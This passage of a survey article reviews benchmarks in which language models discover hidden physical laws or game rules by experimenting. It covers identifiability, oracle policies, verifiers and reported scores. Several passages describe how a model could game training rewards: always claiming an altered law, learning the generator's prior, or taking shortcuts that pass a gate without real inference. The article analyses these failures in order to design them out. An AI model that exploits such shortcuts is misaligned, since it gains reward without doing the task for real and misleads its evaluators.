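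Each law appears in three settings, which gives 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, an experiment returns the output of the law itself. In the "simple" and "complex" systems, the law is one of several linked equations. The prompt gives all the equations except the hidden law, and the model sees only the system's final outputs. For instance, if the simulator reported only how far a body moved in a second, the model would have to work back from the distance to the force.

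An answer counts as correct if it has the same mathematical form as the hidden law, whatever values it gives the physical constants. The original study tested 11 models, and these are the results for six of them, as percentages of laws found:

| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex system, easy | Complex system, hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
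| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 4.9 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 5.6 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 2.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

Four of these models performed almost equally well on easy laws in isolation, but only GPT-5 found more than a few of the hard laws in complex systems. A small amount of measurement noise also reduced accuracy sharply. Access to a code interpreter helped weaker models but hurt stronger ones, which Zheng, Tam and colleagues attribute to switching too early from exploring the system to fitting a formula. In the failed oscillator run, the model similarly settled on a law before exploring widely enough.

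The newest scores come from three smaller models, which Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, a preprint dated November. They ran each model with an ordinary loop of reasoning and acting, then with a scaffold called EpiCompass. It keeps a tree of the model's hypotheses and records whether each experiment supports or contradicts each hypothesis. Before the final submission, it shows the model the whole tree and lets it reconsider.

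Average scores on *NewtonBench* rose from 46.6% to 60.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 37.7% to 53.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 66.5% to 72.1% for Muse-Glimmer-30B. None of the three exceeded 18% on hard laws in complex systems, even with the scaffold. The best average is still below GPT-5's average from a year earlier, but Yu and colleagues tested no large frontier model, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

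The analysis of Flash-Lite's attempts is more informative about why models fail. Without the scaffold, the model made a claim that its own data didn't support in 25.1% of attempts. In 15.7%, it recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The scaffold lowered these rates to 19.8% and 9.5%.

Yu and colleagues also ran the three models on *DiscoverPhysics*, where Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 18.2% of worlds in three attempts, or 36.4% with the scaffold. All their pass rates are multiples of 1/33, which suggests three attempts at each of the 11 worlds that Wiemann and colleagues made public, so the rates aren't comparable with the scores on all 22. Without the scaffold, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only one of the three to pass any *DiscoverPhysics* world, yet it had the lowest average on *NewtonBench*. Finding altered textbook laws may take rather different skills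 from working out an unfamiliar world.

Mandve and Fernando took much of the experimental design away from the model. Their program first varies one input at a time and then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the data. For the altered law of gravitation,

$$\log F = \log G' + \log m_1 + \log m_2 - 3 \log r,$$

so the slopes are the exponents. On medium laws by themselves, the program helped GPT-4.1 find 43.1% of the laws with 8.9 measurements per task, compared with 37.5% and 43.0 measurements when GPT-4.1 worked freely with a code interpreter. They limited the program to small batches of measurements, which may explain part of the saving.

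They also tested whether it helps to measure where the model's candidate laws disagree most. With GPT-4.1 and a code interpreter, the two versions that did so each recovered 10 laws in 24 trials, while one that picked its later measurements at random recovered 11. Perhaps the opening measurements had already provided most of the information needed to identify a power law. No configuration found the altered laws for harmonic motion, polarised light or Bose–Einstein occupation. The textbook laws for the last two contain a cosine and an exponential, which don't become straight lines when one takes logarithms.

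Altering a law makes the memorised answer wrong, but the original can still give a model a good first guess, because a law one or two changes away from the textbook version usually keeps most of its structure. The model also knows which quantities matter, because the task names them. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which reuses *NewtonBench*, notes this limit of altered laws, and Wiemann and colleagues give it as a reason for their stranger worlds.

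A model can memorise a fixed list of altered laws. Zheng, Tam and colleagues published all 108 of theirs, so a model trained after October 2025 may have been trained on them. Wiemann and colleagues keep half their worlds private to prevent this. A generator that keeps making new alterations would protect better against memorisation, though someone would still have to screen out implausible laws or write a program to do it.

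*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) deals with recall by controlling how much prior knowledge the model receives about each of 97 physics problems, which makes it possible to measure how much that knowledge contributes. *SciGame* (2026) uses both real and counterfactual worlds.

### Noticing that something is wrong

All these prompts tell the model that there is a law to find, but those in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) do not. The study simulated 15 rooms containing balls and boxes. One follows ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law. In one of them, two balls rise together whenever they are close. In another, a constant force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object suspends the force for ten units of time.

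The model is prompted to explore freely for up to 100 turns. It can push, throw, grasp and release objects, and build apparatus such as a pendulum. At the end it writes a report that cites the turns supporting each conclusion. For a discovery to count, the model must state the law correctly, with its conditions, and every claim in the report must have recorded evidence.

GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. Astra's reports passed the evidence check in 97.6% of runs but usually covered only part of the law, such as an attraction between the particular balls it had tested. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7% of runs, close to Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. One unsupported claim fails a report, so a model that scored zero may still have noticed something. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same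 developer as Astra, and Astra itself reviewed the apparatus designs. An independent judge would make the gap between Astra and the other models more convincing.

In the room with the northward force, the red ball started moving while Astra was holding a blue one. Astra postponed its planned collision, measured the delay, and found that a push or throw stopped the force for ten units. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but continued with its plan.

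Astra also chose a good test in a room where a red ball and a blue ball swapped colours each time they collided. The balls could have been exchanging colours, or each could have been flipping between red and blue. Astra collided two red balls, which would both stay red if they exchanged colours and both turn blue if each flipped. Both stayed red, so the balls were exchanging colours.

Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for Astra. When they told it to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. A limit of 500 turns did not improve the rate, because Astra stopped after about 40 turns under either limit. Without the option to build apparatus, the rate fell to 4.8%.

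The ordinary room served as a control. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports about it because they claimed an altered law or explained ordinary behaviour without enough evidence. In one report, for example, DeepSeek-Flash noted that a ball travelled further on a grey tile after equal pushes and concluded that the tile had low friction, but the ball was already moving before each push. If every training world has a hidden alteration, a model can earn reward by always reporting one, so a training set needs some unaltered worlds.

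A model may also notice that its theory is wrong without being able to build a better one. In *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an introduction teaches the model that every visible object works independently at its own rate. This is exactly true in the introductory cases but false in the world that follows, where several visible objects may be parts of one hidden individual that acts through one part per time step, taking turns among them. At the end, the model has to predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never seen.

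When the 11 models had to work out the hidden structure unaided, they gave up the taught theory in 46.1% of episodes on average, but none proposed the hidden individuals. When the researchers then described the law without its numerical details, the models carried out three times as many interventions but established only about one more of the world's 18 findings. No system predicted all three readings within 200 actions. A scripted route can collect the necessary readings in 39, so 200 actions were enough to gather the evidence, although the script's writers already knew where to find them.

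### Games with a secret rule

Games offer a simpler setting in which every move tests a guess. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Game of Hidden Rules. Nine pieces of various shapes and colours lie on a 6 × 6 board with a bucket at each corner. The player has to put every piece in a bucket, and a hidden rule determines which placements the game accepts. A rule might require all square pieces to go in one bucket, or make the right bucket depend on where a piece lies. An accepted move earns 0 and a rejected one −1.

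For some rules, one can work out how well a perfect player would do. Suppose each of the four shapes has its own bucket, all four shapes are on the board, and the player knows this much but not which shape goes where. A player who guesses at random each time makes three mistakes per piece on average, or 27 in all. One who remembers the result for each shape makes 1.5 mistakes per shape, or 6. A player who also rules out buckets that belong to other shapes expects

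$$1.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 3$$

mistakes. Scores of −27, −6 and −3 therefore correspond to different amounts of inference.

Mathew and colleagues trained transformer networks with reinforcement learning, first on one rule at a time and then on combinations and sequences of rules to look for transfer. A network that practises a single rule over many games can learn it gradually, so good play at the end doesn't necessarily mean the network can infer a new rule within one game.

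DeepMind's *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is a game designed so that agents can be compared with a perfect player. Players use potions to turn stones into more valuable ones, and a generator draws new hidden rules for the potions in every episode. The researchers knew the prior over these rules, so they could program an ideal observer that updates its beliefs after every potion and acts on them. Their reinforcement-learning agents earned roughly half its score, about as much as a simple heuristic that learned nothing about the potions. Without the ideal observer, it would have been hard to tell whether the game was difficult or the agents were poor at it.

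XLand, another DeepMind project from 2021, generated a far larger variety of three-dimensional games. Its first version told players their goals, and a 2023 version added hidden rules for combining objects. XLand's games are too varied to have an exact ideal player like the one in *Alchemy*. In 2023, DeepMind compared its agent with people.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra et al., 2026) separates finding a rule from carrying out a plan based on it. In its text games, the player reads accounts of earlier adventures and then has to defeat a new guardian. The right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role. In the compositional form of the rule, the class determines the weapon's size and the role determines its colour, so a ranger who is also a berserker might require a colossal grey weapon. The other forms add two numbers, make the class determine which property the role controls, or make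 one role an exception. Four more tasks use the same forms to determine which extra step the player must take and when. The player can't experiment freely. Wrong inferences use up attempts, and the limit is just high enough to try every possibility.

The study tested six models on 20 variants of each task and recruited seven people for comparison. The best model trailed the people by 13% on success adjusted for efficiency and by 30% on stating the rule. Replacing meaningful names with invented ones made very little difference, so the models weren't relying much on associations between words like "berserker" and particular weapons. Methods designed to improve induction helped with the weapon tasks but not reliably with the extra steps.

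### Whether more reasoning helps

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason at length did worse at inferring hidden rules. The researchers altered chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack. In the chess task, the model reads 10 to 12 moves and has to state the rule each piece follows. Some pieces follow ordinary rules and others follow special ones, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Each game uses four of six ordinary rules and four of six special ones, and the researchers included every combination, for a total of 15 × 15 = 225 games.

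Most of the eight models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one special chess rule, models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored under 25%. The gap was similar in the other three games. The study later appeared at NeurIPS as *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*.

Jin and colleagues explain the gap with a model of reasoning as a series of corrections. If e<sub>k</sub> is the error after step k, then

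$$e_k = (1 - \gamma_k \alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k \varepsilon_k,$$

where α measures how well the step's question addresses what is still wrong, γ how far the answer shifts the model's belief, and ε the noise in that answer. A well-chosen question shrinks the error, and a misleading one, with negative α, increases it. From this they derive an expected error that first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer.

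The rise depends on one part of the formula. If α and γ stay constant, with ρ = 1 − γα between −1 and 1, the initial error and the noise together contribute

$$S + (b_0 - S)\,\rho^{2N}$$

after N steps, where b<sub>0</sub> is the initial squared error and S is the level at which the noise settles. This quantity moves steadily towards S and never turns round. The later rise must then come from a third term, which represents variation in the quality of the questions. So the theory shows how long reasoning could do harm, but it doesn't establish that this happened in the games.

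Other evidence suggests that reasoning helps. On *NewtonBench*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found 43.4% of laws, while DeepSeek-V3 found only 8.9%. In the number-triple experiments by Jhaveri and colleagues, longer reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate. The comparison in the games was also uneven, because Jin and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 against the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The tasks differ too. A model that reads a short transcript can't test its ideas, so further reasoning may only elaborate a wrong guess, whereas in an interactive world further reasoning can lead to a better experiment.

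### Playing well without stating the rule

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, also requires models to discover how unfamiliar games work. But models are scored on their play and never have to state a rule, so a high score shows that a model can play the game successfully, not that it has recovered the rule over the whole domain. The games are also made by hand, which limits the supply for training, whereas a generator can keep producing new ones.

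## Making the rule findable, and findable only by inference

In some generated worlds, the permitted experiments may not reveal enough to find the rule. A designer can check for this mathematically or by running a scripted solver that reasons without error. In other worlds, a solver may be able to earn the reward without looking for the rule, which a designer can check for by running scripted solvers that don't reason.

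### When two laws give the same readings

Suppose an object circles a fixed centre, and a solver has to find out how the centre's pull depends on distance. The acceleration a(r) could be 1/r² or 1/r<sup>1.5</sup>, in units that make both equal to 1 at r = 1. On a circular orbit the acceleration is v²/r, so the pull determines the speed v and the period T:

$$v = \sqrt{r\,a(r)}, \qquad T = \frac{2\pi r}{v} = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r}{a(r)}}.$$

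At r = 1 both laws give a speed of 1 and a period of 2π, about 6.28, so the object is in the same place at every moment under either law. A solver that can only watch this orbit cannot tell the laws apart, however long it watches and however good its instruments are. At r = 4, the inverse-square law gives a period of 2π × 4<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 50.3 and the other law gives 2π × 4<sup>1.25</sup> ≈ 35.5, so timing one orbit at that distance is enough to distinguish the laws, even with an imprecise clock.

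In general, two worlds w and v are equivalent if every permitted experiment a gives the same probability distribution of readings Y in both:

$$w \sim v \iff P_w(Y \mid a) = P_v(Y \mid a) \ \text{ for every permitted } a.$$

A world's rule is identifiable if no equivalent world has a different rule. Identifiability depends on the permitted experiments as much as on the rule. A solver can't distinguish two equivalent worlds by planning its experiments cleverly, because the first experiment has the same distribution of readings in both, the same reading leads the solver to the same next choice, and so on to the end of the session.

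No reward can fairly separate equivalent worlds. Suppose the verifier accepts only the law the generator drew, and the generator draws the inverse-square law with probability p. A solver limited to the orbit at r = 1 answers "inverse-square" with some probability q, which has to be the same under both laws. Its expected reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) \le \max(p,\, 1-p).$$

If p is 0.7, the model's best strategy is to always answer "inverse-square" and earn 0.7. Training would reward this, so the model would learn the generator's prior and nothing about orbits. The designer can permit an orbit at another radius, accept either law as correct, or discard the world.

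### Recovering any law in a class

Laws with very different forms can also predict the same observations. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares an inverse-square pull with one that grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. Both give the same circular orbit at r = 1. But if the experimenter releases the object from rest at r = 2, its initial acceleration toward the centre is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances from the centre differ by 0.138.

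If each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, a solver that picks the law with the closer prediction is wrong about 25% of the time after one release and about 1.5% of the time after averaging ten. With the circular orbit, it is wrong 50% of the time no matter how many runs it averages.

Yuan and Liu's main result extends this comparison to classes with infinitely many laws. They ask when a solver with a large enough budget can make its expected error as small as it likes, even for the worst law in the class. The answer is that it can do so exactly when every pair of different laws has some permitted experiment that separates them. The theorem has conditions:

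- The set of possible worlds must be compact, which roughly means that a finite number of representative worlds can approximate all of them to any given precision.
- The law and the average readings must change continuously from one world to the next.
- The random measurement error must have a known distribution that is the same in every world.
- Each experiment must produce a unique motion that lasts until the final reading.

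Without compactness, there could be an endless series of pairs, each harder to separate than the last, so no single budget would be enough for all of them. A finite list of laws meets the compactness and continuity conditions automatically. If a designer's generator draws from such a list and the simulator meets the other conditions, the designer only has to check the pairs.

If a solver's observations can't distinguish two different laws, its worst-case squared error can't fall below a quarter of the squared distance between them. The solver achieves that minimum by submitting the average of the two laws, which is a reasonable estimate but matches neither law. If the verifier accepts only the true law, the solver has to guess between the two. Yuan and Liu note that a larger model doesn't lower the minimum error.

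The proof that recovery is possible lists representative worlds and chooses the one whose predicted readings are closest to the data. It guarantees that enough data exist, but the search could still take far too much computation. Recovery can also require a lot of data. Suppose a particle moves in a plane and the solver knows only that its law has no abrupt jumps (technically, that it is Lipschitz). Halving the permitted squared error then requires about 16 times as much experimentation, according to Yuan and Liu's formula. The solver can avoid most of this experimentation if the generator draws from a limited grammar of laws.

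### Hidden charges that enter only as a product

Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, built a simulated world whose designer can switch identifiability on and off without changing the law. In their "Alien Universe", two bodies attract each other, and also repel each other with a strength proportional to βs₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are hidden charges and β is a constant. The charges also affect the bodies' sideways motion, but only through their product, so charges of 1 and 1 give exactly the same trajectories as charges of 2 and 0.5.

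With one pair of bodies, the product of their charges is a single number, and a solver has no reason to attribute it to the bodies rather than to the law. When the solver sees several pairs with different charges, no single constant fits the repulsion in all of them, so the bodies must differ in some hidden property. Even then, the solver can't find the charges themselves, because doubling every charge and dividing the constants that multiply their products by four leaves all the motions unchanged. A verifier can therefore fairly require the product structure but not the value of s₁.

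A simpler formula shows how a program can detect this kind of problem. Suppose the amplitude of an effect is A = βq<sup>p</sup>, where q is a known charge product and β and p are unknown. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log A = \log \beta + p \log q.$$

One system gives one equation for two unknowns. If q = 1, then A = β whatever p is. A second system with q = 2 supplies the missing equation.

Shetty and Braga-Neto's program does the same for more complicated models by calculating how much each predicted reading changes when each unknown constant changes slightly. If some combination of changes leaves every reading unchanged, the data can't determine that combination. The program then tests whether any experiment of the same kind could. It reports one of three results: the data are sufficient and the solver should keep thinking, another experiment of the same kind would help, or only a different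 kind of experiment would help.

One example is a drug taken by mouth. Its concentration in the blood depends on the fraction F of the dose that the body absorbs and the volume V that the drug spreads through, but only through the ratio F/V. Taking four times as many blood samples doesn't separate F from V, nor does sampling for 72 hours instead of 24. Pharmacologists already separate them by injecting the drug into a vein, so that all of it reaches the blood and F is known to be 1.

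The test can give the wrong answer at special values. If a reading equals b³x² and b is 0, a slight change in b has no first-order effect on the reading, even though a measurement at any nonzero x would determine b. Shetty and Braga-Neto found that an earlier version of their program made this mistake, and the program now also checks nearby values.

In the Alien Universe, language-model agents that saw several pairs of bodies inferred a hidden property in 8 of 8 runs, compared with 1 of 8 for agents that saw one pair. This is weak evidence about the agents' ability, because the prompt for the several-pairs runs also said that the bodies differed in an unobserved property and gave the symbols for it. Those agents also had extra fitting tools, and agents that saw one pair could not have passed the stricter scoring test for the hidden property. Shetty and Braga-Neto acknowledge all this and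 treat the result as a check that the switch works.

### A graded difference that no experiment could show

Shetty and Braga-Neto also audited the 11 public worlds of *DiscoverPhysics*, the benchmark of altered force laws in which a language model grades the solver's explanation. For each world, they listed what an explanation needed for the top grade. They then used the benchmark's own simulator to test whether any of 65 permitted experiments could distinguish the true law from rival laws that would lose marks under the grading instructions.

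In two worlds, none could. The instructions gave the top grade for naming a "fractional" field equation and a lower one for naming an ordinary power law. But for a fractional equation with parameter α, the simulated force is exactly

$$F \propto \frac{1}{r^{\,3-2\alpha}}.$$

The force is inverse-square in the world with α = 0.5 and proportional to 1/r<sup>1.5</sup> in the world with α = 0.75. Describing a world by its α or by its force law predicts the same motion in every experiment. Qwen3.5-397B therefore had the right force when it submitted an inverse-square law, but it lost half its marks for that answer. The instructions for the α = 0.5 world were also wrong. They showed the law with α = 0.75 and described a force that falls off more slowly than usual, but the simulated force falls off faster than the ordinary two-dimensional force of 1/r.

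On the benchmark's leaderboard, all 15 results with accurate trajectories in these two worlds failed on explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in identifiable worlds (p = 0.012). This comparison is less convincing than the algebra. Eleven of the 15 results come from one world with one set of grading instructions, so they aren't independent. All six accurate results in a world with a hidden extra dimension also failed on explanation, even though the right experiments could have settled every graded claim there. Models also scored poorly in the dark-matter world, which the audit found identifiable. Unless some of the private worlds have similar faults, the two faulty worlds explain at most two of the 11 worlds that Claude Opus 4.7 failed in all five attempts.

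Wiemann and colleagues presented the benchmark in May 2026, five months before the audit. They don't address the problem in their paper, but they do argue for grading explanations separately from predictions. They note that physicists had the Lorentz transformations before Einstein derived them from the constant speed of light. But they value such explanations for carrying over to new situations, and inside *DiscoverPhysics*, calling a force "fractional" adds no predictions to those of the power law.

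### Five tests for 32 samples

An identifiable rule can still be out of reach if the solver has too few experiments. The minimum is easy to calculate in group testing, one of the families in Lorup's *Openhagen Worlds*. Exactly one of 32 samples is contaminated. The solver can pool any set of samples and test the pool, which comes out positive if it contains the contaminated one. A series of t yes-or-no tests has at most 2<sup>t</sup> different sets of results, and each sample needs its own, so

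$$2^t \ge 32, \qquad t \ge \log_2 32 = 5.$$

Five tests are enough if each one halves the number of samples that could be contaminated. In Lorup's illustration, the solver tests samples 1 to 16 and gets a negative. It then gets a positive for 17 to 24, a negative for 17 to 20, a positive for 21 and 22 together, and a negative for 21, so the contaminated sample is number 22.

The budget at this level is exactly five tests, so a solver can't waste any. A solver that tests five samples one at a time and then guesses if it hasn't found the right one succeeds with probability 6/32, or about 0.19. Lorup measured the same rate for his non-reasoning policy at this level.

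Counting possible results gives a minimum number of experiments but doesn't guarantee that a plan with that many exists. A balance has three possible outcomes, so three weighings can distinguish at most 27 cases. If one of 13 coins is too heavy or too light, there are only 26 cases, yet three weighings aren't always enough. Ten cases remain if the solver first weighs four coins against four and they balance, or five against five and they don't, but the two weighings left can distinguish at most nine. Yuan and Liu similarly warn that an apparatus can reveal a lot about a minor part of a physical law while hiding what matters most.

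An oracle policy is a practical way to check whether a good enough plan exists. It gets the same observations as the model and has no access to the hidden rule. It starts with all the rules the generator could have drawn. After each reading, it removes the rules that conflict with that reading and chooses the experiment that best splits the rest. It answers when one rule remains. When readings are noisy, it keeps a probability for each rule instead of removing rules.

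If a share p of the remaining, equally likely rules predicts "yes", the expected information from a test is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. With 32 suspects, a pool of 16 gives 1 bit, a pool of 8 gives 0.81, and a single sample gives 0.20.

The same calculation shows what went wrong for Wason's students. Suppose a solver knows that (2, 4, 6) fits and has four equally likely rules left:

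| Triple to test | Strictly increasing | Never decreasing | Increasing in equal steps | Each two more than the last | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 5) | fits | fits | fits | fits | 0 bits |
| (2, 2, 6) | no | fits | no | no | 0.81 bits |
| (1, 2, 9) | fits | fits | no | no | 1 bit |

The students' favourite kind of test, such as (1, 3, 5), gives no information. An oracle tests (1, 2, 9) first. If that triple fits, testing (2, 2, 6) separates the two remaining rules. If it doesn't, testing (1, 2, 3) separates them. Two tests are enough to identify any of the four rules. An oracle's success shows that the available evidence can be enough, but its failure doesn't prove that a world is impossible to solve, because looking only one test ahead may miss the shortest plan.

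### Admitting a level only if guessing fails

Lorup uses oracle policies to decide which difficulty levels to include in *Openhagen Worlds*, which he released in November 2026. He first filters out worlds in which the permitted experiments can't make the required distinctions, citing Shetty and Braga-Neto's audit as an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Then he runs scripted policies on 64 worlds at each level and admits the level only if they all meet these limits:

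| Policy | Required success rate | Measured on the 92 core levels | Measured on the 86 frontier levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | at least 0.75 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.78–1.00 |
| Strongest plausible policy that doesn't reason | at most 0.25 | up to 0.19 | up to 0.14 |
| Each gated shortcut | at most 0.35 | up to 0.33 | up to 0.31 |

The non-reasoning policy depends on the family. For example, it may probe in a fixed order or fit a regression to data it didn't collect by experiment. The shortcuts are habits that could be mistaken for skill, such as measuring only at the two safety limits. One shortcut is to submit the correct answer to a different world, which would often succeed if the generator drew a few answers too frequently. The model receives the complete scoring rule, including any tolerance, so it can't fail because of an undisclosed condition.

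A recorded oracle run in the causal-intervention family shows how an experiment defeats a shortcut. The solver has to find the direct causes of a quantity called growth. The candidates are humidity, pressure and turbidity, and a hidden common cause drives both growth and humidity. A regression on the initial data would therefore wrongly name humidity as a direct cause. The oracle set each candidate to a high value in turn:

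| Intervention | Change in the variable it set | Change in pressure | Change in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure set to 18.2 | +5.8 | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Humidity set to 13.3 | +4.9 | +5.5 | +6.7 |
| Turbidity set to 27.8 | +5.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Growth rises by about 1.3 for each unit of pressure. When the oracle raised humidity, pressure rose by 5.5, which by itself should raise growth by about 7.1. The measured rise was 6.7. Under the task's stated rules, every direct effect is at least 0.6 per unit in either direction, so a direct effect of humidity would have moved growth by at least about 3 more units, and one from turbidity by at least about 3.5. The oracle correctly answered that pressure is the only direct cause.

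The gate has weaknesses. With 64 worlds, a policy whose true success rate is 0.30 has nearly one chance in four of scoring 0.25 or less. Lorup reduced this risk on the frontier levels by requiring them to pass on two separate sets of 64. Another weakness is that he exempted one non-reasoning habit from the limits. In the longer tasks of a family about designing controllers, tuning the outer control loop as if the inner one were perfect succeeds in 0.44 to 0.72 of worlds. A shortcut that stays under the limit can still attract a model in training, as happened in one of Lorup's own runs.

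The gate can't exclude shortcuts that nobody has thought of, as Lorup says. He is the only author and wrote the worlds, the oracles and the shortcuts. Outside researchers are badly placed to look for other shortcuts because the generators are available only to partners under licence. Anyone with an access token can test a model on the core levels through a hosted service, and 48 sample worlds from two families are public, but neither lets an outsider repeat the gate's measurements across the whole suite.

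### Choosing experiments or interpreting them

A high oracle score and a low score for guessing don't show which part of the reasoning is difficult, so for some families Lorup ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order and gave the readings to the oracle to interpret. If the oracle still succeeds, the solver doesn't need to choose its experiments well, and the difficulty is in the analysis.

In mechanism discrimination, where the solver decides which of four mechanisms produced its measurements, the fixed order succeeded in 98% to 100% of worlds. In rule induction, which uses the 1,000 triples of digits, it succeeded in 28%, 25% and 2% of worlds at the three core levels. When the oracle chose the triples, these rates rose to 100%, 100% and 89% with the same method of analysis. In families such as locating an insert in a heated plate, the fixed order succeeded in 47% to 58% of worlds.

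A designer who wants to train experimental design should therefore use families like rule induction, since a model can do well at mechanism discrimination with experiments chosen in advance. But a low score for the fixed order doesn't always mean the solver has to react to each result. In a family about finding pairs of genes that a cell can't lose together, the fixed order succeeded in at most 17% of worlds, yet a plan made beforehand from the map of gene interactions solves these worlds.

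### Where strong models still fail

Lorup's frontier levels include harder single questions and "campaigns", in which the solver answers several questions in a row about one hidden system. All the experiments in a campaign share one budget, and a single wrong answer fails the whole campaign. These are the results on one world from each of 14 families at each level:

| Task | Worlds | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum effort | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, default effort | Oracle |
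|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder single questions | 42 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 38 |
| Campaigns of three or five stages | 28 | 26 | 21 | 11 | 28 |
| Campaigns of eight or more stages | 14 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| All | 84 | 71 | 57 | 32 | 79 |

Much of the apparent difficulty came from limits on how much a model could write. Flash could use at most 16,384 tokens per decision at default effort and 393,216 at maximum effort. Lorup had also tuned these levels to be hard for Flash, which makes Flash's scores look worse than they would on levels chosen independently. Each family had only one world per level, so the results are weak evidence about any particular family.

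GPT-6.1 Sol almost matched the oracle on single questions but fell well behind in the longest campaigns, where older readings disappear from view and the model has to use a small notebook to record what it will need. That makes the campaigns much harder. In group testing, for example, Flash at default effort solved 96% of five-stage campaigns, where it could still see its earlier results, but only 6% of eight-stage ones.

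Lorup then tried longer campaigns outside the evaluated suite. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 0 of 8 at each of the two longest rule-induction levels, while the oracle solved all 16. A model with a 30% success rate would fail all eight attempts about 6% of the time, so neither result alone rules out a modest success rate. The model never failed a long campaign because of a badly formatted answer. In the failures Lorup examined, readings had left the model's view before it recorded them, or it had written notes without the numbers.

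These are failures of memory and planning under a restriction Lorup imposed, and he didn't test whether the model would succeed if it could see its full record. But memory can't be the whole problem in rule induction. On three levels of single questions about number triples, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8, 7 and 4 of 16 worlds, while the oracle solved 14 of 16 at each level. By contrast, GPT-6.1 Sol solved at least 7 of 8 group-testing worlds in which one or two test results were false and, without help, designed pools that corrected for the errors.

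## Checking whether the stated rule is the true one

A solver with enough evidence still has to state its rule, and the verifier has to check whether the stated rule is correct. If the verifier accepts a wrong rule during training, it rewards something other than finding the true rule. If it rejects a correct one, the solver gets no reward for succeeding.

### One law, six answers and five checks

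Suppose the force that pulls a pendulum back towards rest is sin θ at an angle of θ radians, in suitable units. The solver may measure at any hundredth of a radian from 0 to 3.14, which makes 315 angles, and the instrument rounds each force to two decimals. The solver has measured only at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 radians, and the readings were the same four numbers, because the sine of a small angle is almost equal to the angle. Six possible answers fare as follows:

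| Answer | The four readings | Fresh angles up to 0.20 | Ten random angles above 0.20 | Same formula, ignoring constants | All 315 angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin θ | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| cos(θ − π/2) | passes | passes | passes | depends on the checker | passes |
| sin θ, but 0 at exactly 1.00 | passes | passes | usually passes | fails | fails |
| 2 sin(θ/2) | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
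| θ | passes | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| The four readings, and 0 elsewhere | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Checking an answer against the given examples is the weakest test. It never rejects the true rule when the readings contain no random error, but here it also accepts the other answers, six in all, including a bare list of the readings. Testing on new angles from the same range rules out the list but not the answer θ, which matches sin θ to two decimals for all angles up to 0.20.

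Testing outside the range exposes the wrong rule. At 3 radians, θ predicts a force of 3.00, but the true force is 0.14. An intervention can also expose a wrong causal rule, as in Lorup's example of humidity and growth.

Testing outside the range also rejects 2 sin(θ/2), which has the right form but the wrong constants. At small angles, A sin(kθ) is close to Akθ, so the readings there determine the product Ak but not A and k separately. Rejecting the rule is a mistake if the task requires only the form of the law, not its exact constants.

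A symbolic check compares formulas instead of numbers. If the true rule is sin θ, a check that ignores constants wrongly accepts 2 sin(θ/2). A symbolic check may also reject cos(θ − π/2), which equals sin θ at every angle, if its simplification rules don't include that identity.

Comparing the outputs at all 315 angles tests behavioural equivalence, and it accepts only the two correct formulas. It rejects the answer that is wrong at a single angle, which a test at ten random angles above 0.20 would accept 97% of the time.

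In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup uses behavioural equivalence to check several kinds of answer that can be written in many ways. Besides checking rules about number triples this way, his verifiers compare a repaired program with the correct one on every input, and compare automata (simple machines described below) on all strings. For a molecule, they check which atoms bond to which, so the notation doesn't matter. If the answer is a design, such as a controller, they simulate it on the true system. They accept continuous quantities within a tolerance, which is unavoidable because nobody can infer a constant exactly from noisy readings, but any tolerance also lets in some wrong values close to the true one.

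### Why no verifier can compare all programs

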